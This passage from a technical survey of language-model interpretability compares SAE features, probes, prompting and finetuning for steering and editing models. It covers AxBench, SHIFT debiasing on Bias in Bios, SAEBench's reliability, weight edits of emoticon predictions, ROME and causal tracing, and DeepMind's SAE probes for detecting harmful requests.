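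A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

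They also measured detection, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text containing the concept than to one without it. The averages were:

| Method | Examples used per concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | 72 with the concept | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 72 with, 72 without | 0.938 | 0.543 |
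| Difference between average activations | 72 with, 72 without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 72 with, 72 without | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 72 with, 72 without | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. These results are empirical evidence of the gap between detection and steering that Guo and colleagues describe theoretically.

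These results are weaker evidence against SAEs as such. An automatic process labelled the features from their activations and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, often missed abstract concepts. Steering with a badly labelled feature scores poorly even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect on something else. Prompting also has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

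### Choosing features by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed the poor results to the choice of features. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, and features with high input scores were relatively ineffective. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times better on average, which matched supervised methods. The paper covers only residual stream features in Gemma 2 models, steered one at a time.

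Dropping the concepts that score worst can raise the average without any feature steering better. If three concepts out of ten score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.15. Dropping the seven failures raises it to 0.5, but those seven still have no working feature. A fair comparison also has to report how many concepts remain.

*From Input to Output* (2026) filters features for 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B. It uses a language model to judge each feature from descriptions of its activating text and its effects, then averages steering scores over different shares of concepts kept. This filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both figures use the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. A 23.2% gain would raise the unfiltered score of 0.140 to about 0.17, far below the 0.731 that Wu and colleagues reported for prompting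 at the same layer.

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* selects features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities. It reports that this improves steering by 52.52% over selecting them by output score, across three language models. It also finds only a weak relationship between interpretability and steering, with a rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs or features steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared among features selected by the new criterion.

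Yet better labels can help even without a causal test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features by matching their activations to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference.

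Activations can identify useful features when the labels are good. But this approach uses human tags, and selecting the best matches favours topics that the SAE represents clearly. The LoRA figure was also measured on different concepts, and prompting improved with the simpler labels. By 2026, selected SAE features could match light finetuning on some topics but still steered less well than prompting.

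### Effects on unrelated outputs

Steering can also change things it wasn't meant to. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. One is instability, where the same feature changes the output differently in different contexts. The other is collateral change, which is the number of later SAE features that shift by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

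Duan's main stability score compares the effect in each context with the average effect, using the absolute value of their cosine similarity. Suppose steering changes two logits by (3, 0) in one context and (−1, 0) in another. The average is (1, 0), and the cosines are 1 and −1. The score is a perfect 1, even though the feature raises a logit in one context and lowers it in the other. Duan also defines a signed version, which would be 0 here. The signed version is more useful for someone who wants predictable steering.

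Duan could partly predict side effects before steering, using information such as how close a feature's direction is to others and which features tend to be active with it. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and caused less collateral change on new texts. In Pythia-70M, only stability reliably improved. In Llama-3.1-8B, only collateral change reliably improved, and Gemma-2-2B showed a partial improvement, also only in collateral change. The best predictors differed between models, so each new model needs its own measurements.

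These tests added each feature's direction at a strength of 1. Jørgensen and Hansen set features to strengths between 100 and 575 in Gemma-2-9B. The models and procedures differ, but side effects at a strength of 1 may be weak evidence about steering strong enough to change a whole response.

Overlap between features explains some of the collateral change, because adding to one feature also changes the readings of features with similar directions. Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap and prove that, in a simplified linear model, the average overlap sets an upper bound on the error an intervention causes. The penalty can't remove all overlap, because their SAE has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

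To test the effect on behaviour, researchers swapped features for first names while the model solved mathematics problems. In one case, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" made the model write about Aquaman, but it still got the right answer, 624. Over 3,960 problems, a stronger penalty made such swaps more isolated. The test measured only whether the new name appeared and whether the reasoning stayed intact, so it could have missed changes in style or factual knowledge.

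### Making effects part of the search

Some methods look for parts that account for a change in behaviour, instead of finding features first and testing them later. Goyal and colleagues start from classes of model responses and compress the activations into a few dimensions that have to predict the class. They assume that changing one concept can be enough to change the response, so they also require that, for every two classes, some pair of inputs differ in only one dimension.

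The researchers tested this on short biographies, each paired with a simulated answer to whether the person earned a six-figure salary. The answers depended on occupation and, for middle-income occupations, also on gender. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for keeping the two concepts in separate dimensions, where 1 is perfect. The two SAE features that best predicted the answers averaged 0.08 across layers, with a best score of 0.49. Choosing the SAE features using the true gender and occupation labels raised the best score to 0.76. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers designed the answers to satisfy its assumption.

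In a more realistic test, Goyal and colleagues divided prompts into three classes by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them. The method found two dimensions, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. People had to choose refusal as the behaviour and supply phrases such as "I am sorry" to recognise it. More importantly, the method never changes the model's activations, so the causal claim rests on an assumption. The researchers leave steering to future work.

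Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, do use interventions during the search. Their method needs prompts on which the model does a task, prompts on which it doesn't, and the correct outputs. It looks for a small set of neurons, defined here as coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, in four steps:

1. Compute how much each neuron's average activation differs between the two sets of prompts.
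2. Multiply this difference by a gradient corrected with the rules of relevance patching, to estimate the effect of adding it.
3. Start with the neurons that have the largest estimated effects.
4. Repeatedly change the activations, measure the error in the output, and adjust which neurons to include and how strongly to change each one.

The last step, refinement, matters because the estimates can be wrong and neurons interact. Even among the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on an English-to-French task, some lowered the correct answer's logit. On tasks where the answer appears in the prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 3% accuracy without examples or steering. Changing 64 neurons raised this to 98% with refinement and 65% without it. Across three models and two types of task, average accuracy with 64 neurons was 86–98%.

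This shows that a few neurons are enough to trigger a task, but not that the model needs them when it does the task normally. The selected neurons may also not be specific to one task. When Ernst and colleagues used sets of 256 neurons to steer Gemma-2-9B towards 150 AxBench concepts, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Related concepts tended to share more neurons, so the sets contain some information about the concept, but many of their neurons probably help steer the model towards almost any concept.

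## Editing models through the discovered parts

Someone who understands what a part of a model does should be able to edit that part and predict the result, without changing the model's other behavior. But an edit can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with understanding, so a successful edit is stronger evidence of understanding when simpler methods can't match it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

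Marks and colleagues used a sparse feature circuit to edit a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. They called the method Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that also records each person's gender. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training set were men and all the nurses were women, so it could classify that set perfectly by gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

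The classifier was a linear probe, which makes its decision from a weighted sum of Pythia-70M's activations. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each SAE feature were zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. A person inspected each feature, looking at passages from The Pile that activated it and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
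3. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of people for whom the classifier's answer matches their gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

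| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

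Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method that classifies a text using only how closely it matches a list of concepts. The team also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up, because a person could interpret almost none of them. As in the agreement test, "neuron" here means any coordinate of an activation, which makes neurons look worse than they might otherwise.

Since the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also reveal what the edit cost. Let $a$ be the profession accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Then

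$$\text{profession} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

For the original classifier, $a$ is 99.3% and $b$ is 24.5%. SHIFT raises $b$ to 84.5% but lowers $a$ to 92.5%, so ablating the features also removed some information about profession. Retraining raises $a$ to 95.1% and $b$ to 91.1%. Gender accuracy fell slightly after retraining, even though the classifier could have learned to rely on gender again, since gender still predicted every training label. This suggests that the ablation had removed most of the usable information about gender.

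Only part of this procedure was unsupervised. The SAEs learned their features from unlabelled text, but the researchers used profession labels both to train the classifier and to find its circuit. They used no labels or examples that separated gender from profession. The two comparisons that removed parts using gender labels had this information, as did the classifier trained on balanced data. A person still had to decide that gender was irrelevant, and the passages from The Pile may have helped, since ordinary text mentions female professors and male nurses. The researchers had built the bias into the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably SHIFT would expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

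### Deleting words instead of features

A much simpler edit works almost as well. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* divides the 55 features into the 10 from the embedding SAE, which can respond only to individual tokens, and the 45 from later in the model. Removing just the 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6%, with 72.3% for the worst group. Removing just the 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later features therefore mattered too, but most of the benefit was available from removing the embedding features, which come before the model has done any processing.

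The author then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts instead of using SAEs. A probe on layer 1 of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, the same method reached only 86.5%. A probe on just the embeddings of another model reached 92.7%, so the task barely requires a language model.

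Word deletion requires someone to know about the gender problem in advance, whereas a person reading through the features might discover it. But if SHIFT succeeded here mainly by removing information about particular words, it might fail on a bias that isn't tied to particular words. Marks acknowledged that the result made him less confident about SHIFT on harder tasks, but he maintained that interpretability could still help where no data separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one.

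Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) moves the removal into training. If $v$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, removing it from an activation $x$ leaves

$$x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to it. If this happens throughout training, the model can't reduce its loss by using that direction, so it is less likely to learn the shortcut. It can still learn the shortcut if other directions carry the same information. The word-deletion post lists this work among follow-ups to SHIFT that found promising results on more complex data, but describes their settings as still fairly artificial. None of them had tried to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely flatters the user.

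### SHIFT as a test of SAEs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into two automatic tests for comparing SAEs. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, zeroes a fixed number of SAE features linked to the unwanted concept, and measures how much accuracy on the intended concept improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes. It removes the features most relevant to one class and checks whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others.

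Both tests work without a person inspecting features, and both need labels for the concepts they remove. They apply the probes to stored activations without running the rest of the language model, so a good score shows that an SAE isolates a concept well enough to change a probe's answer. This is a weaker result than successfully editing the model's own behaviour.

The benchmark covered more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, did best at SCR on Gemma-2-2B. With most other designs, larger dictionaries did worse at SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that feature splitting was the cause, since a concept spread over many narrow features is harder to remove by zeroing a few. Removing more features didn't eliminate the problem. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent the tested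 concepts less clearly.

A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on both tests. Chanin trained SAEs and scored them at many points during training. When the tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. When they removed 10 features, the SCR score still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

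Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. For comparison with 35 trained SAEs, he constructed a perfect one that had exactly the right directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features. With 10 features removed, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between the score and how closely their directions matched the true ones depended heavily on the number of features removed:

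| Test | 10 removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

SCR is therefore somewhat informative when it removes few features, but even then the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, recommends against using either test. Karvonen and colleagues put the lead of Matryoshka SAEs at 30–40%, which is probably too large to be noise, but it is less clear that the lead reflects better features. The audit doesn't show that SHIFT fails, because SHIFT relies on a person to judge each feature, unlike the automatic tests.

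SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which does edit a language model, for example by changing the country it associates with Paris to Japan. Chanin found RAVEL's main score highly repeatable. A standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.706, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 by using supervision to learn which directions to edit. But even the SAE's edit relied on 7,000 training examples to select which features to change. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs also matched ordinary ones on RAVEL, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

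### Rewriting one piece of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues edited their four-layer model by hand, using the subcomponents from their decomposition of its weights. They wanted to turn every emoticon, such as ":)" or ";-)", into a surprised face, ":o". (Their paper sometimes calls emoticons "emotions".) Making "o" more likely after every colon would have spoiled times, lists and computer code, so the edit had to apply only where the model was about to write an emoticon.

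In the output matrix of the third layer's MLP, the team found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same character in other uses. They edited one of the six. They kept its input direction $V$ and replaced its output direction $U$:

$$U V^{\top} \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\,V^{\top}$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction the model uses to compute the logit of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent has negative activations on emoticons. If its activation is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, it adds (−2) × (−3) = 6 units in the "o" direction. On a colon in a timetable, where its activation might be −0.05, it adds only 0.15. The edited model never turns the subcomponent off completely, so the edit's side effects depend on how close to zero the activation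 stays on other text.

The edit made the model predict "o" in emoticons, as the team had intended. To measure what else changed, they compared the original and edited models' predictions using KL divergence. One measure covered the 20 tokens on each side of an emoticon, and the other covered text in general, leaving out tokens where the subcomponent was important. They compared these side effects with those of LoRA finetuning, in which they trained the model to predict "o" in the same places while changing other predictions as little as possible:

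| Training examples for LoRA | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| 947 | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, finetuning was more precise than the hand edit. But the researchers had used the subcomponent to find those examples, so the finetuning also benefited from the decomposition. They also note that their edit was the first one they tried. The output still passes through one more layer, which may cause some of the side effects, and another direction might avoid them.

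Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. The edit also tests only their account of when the subcomponent is active. They replaced its output, so the result reveals little about what it originally contributed. Any direction that detects emoticons might have worked. Repeating the edit with a direction from a trained probe would show whether the decomposition had an advantage.

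### Where a fact is and where to change it

An earlier study had already shown that a successful edit can be poor evidence about where a model stores information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copied MLP outputs from the clean run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time. If this raised the probability to 0.462, those layers would have a tracing effect of

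$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5$$

ROME edits a fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix. One edit, for example, would make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

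Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are more convincing because they added three editing methods and four kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in these experiments, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit, like tracing, had to recover the right answer from a noisy input.

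They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so a strong edit in one layer may override information from several others. Tracing and editing could then point to different layers and both be correct, because tracing would show where the model carries the fact during normal use, while editing would show where someone can change the answer.

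The study covered whole layers and short factual prompts, so features and weight subcomponents might behave differently. But the same reasoning limits what the emoticon edit can show, because a large enough change in the "o" direction might work from many places in the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined the converse question of whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. A useful control would be to put the same effort into editing other parts of the model. If those edits worked equally well, the original edit would provide little evidence about the part researchers had chosen.

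This problem affects SHIFT less because it only removes features and adds no new answer. Its weakness is that removing gendered words has much the same effect.

### Whether SAEs help with practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task that matters outside interpretability research. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns anywhere in the activations.

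The training set had 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusals. Some harmful-looking prompts were harmless because they asked only for something like a word count. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as finding synonyms.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was about 0.999. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but the linear probe still did better.

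The SAEs had discarded some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set. The researchers also thought Gemma might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, they decided to prioritise basic SAE research less, though they expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

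Marks objected that the experiment wasn't a good test of SAEs. Even if an SAE described every activation perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few of its features might not generalize better to new data. He thought a fairer test would let a person decide which features a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. This distinction is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should have done better. But the case for SAEs then depends on tasks like the nurse and professor experiment, where deleting words worked about as well.

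SAEs helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery.

Even this use may not need an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first found SAEs promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple alternatives. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage, which disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.
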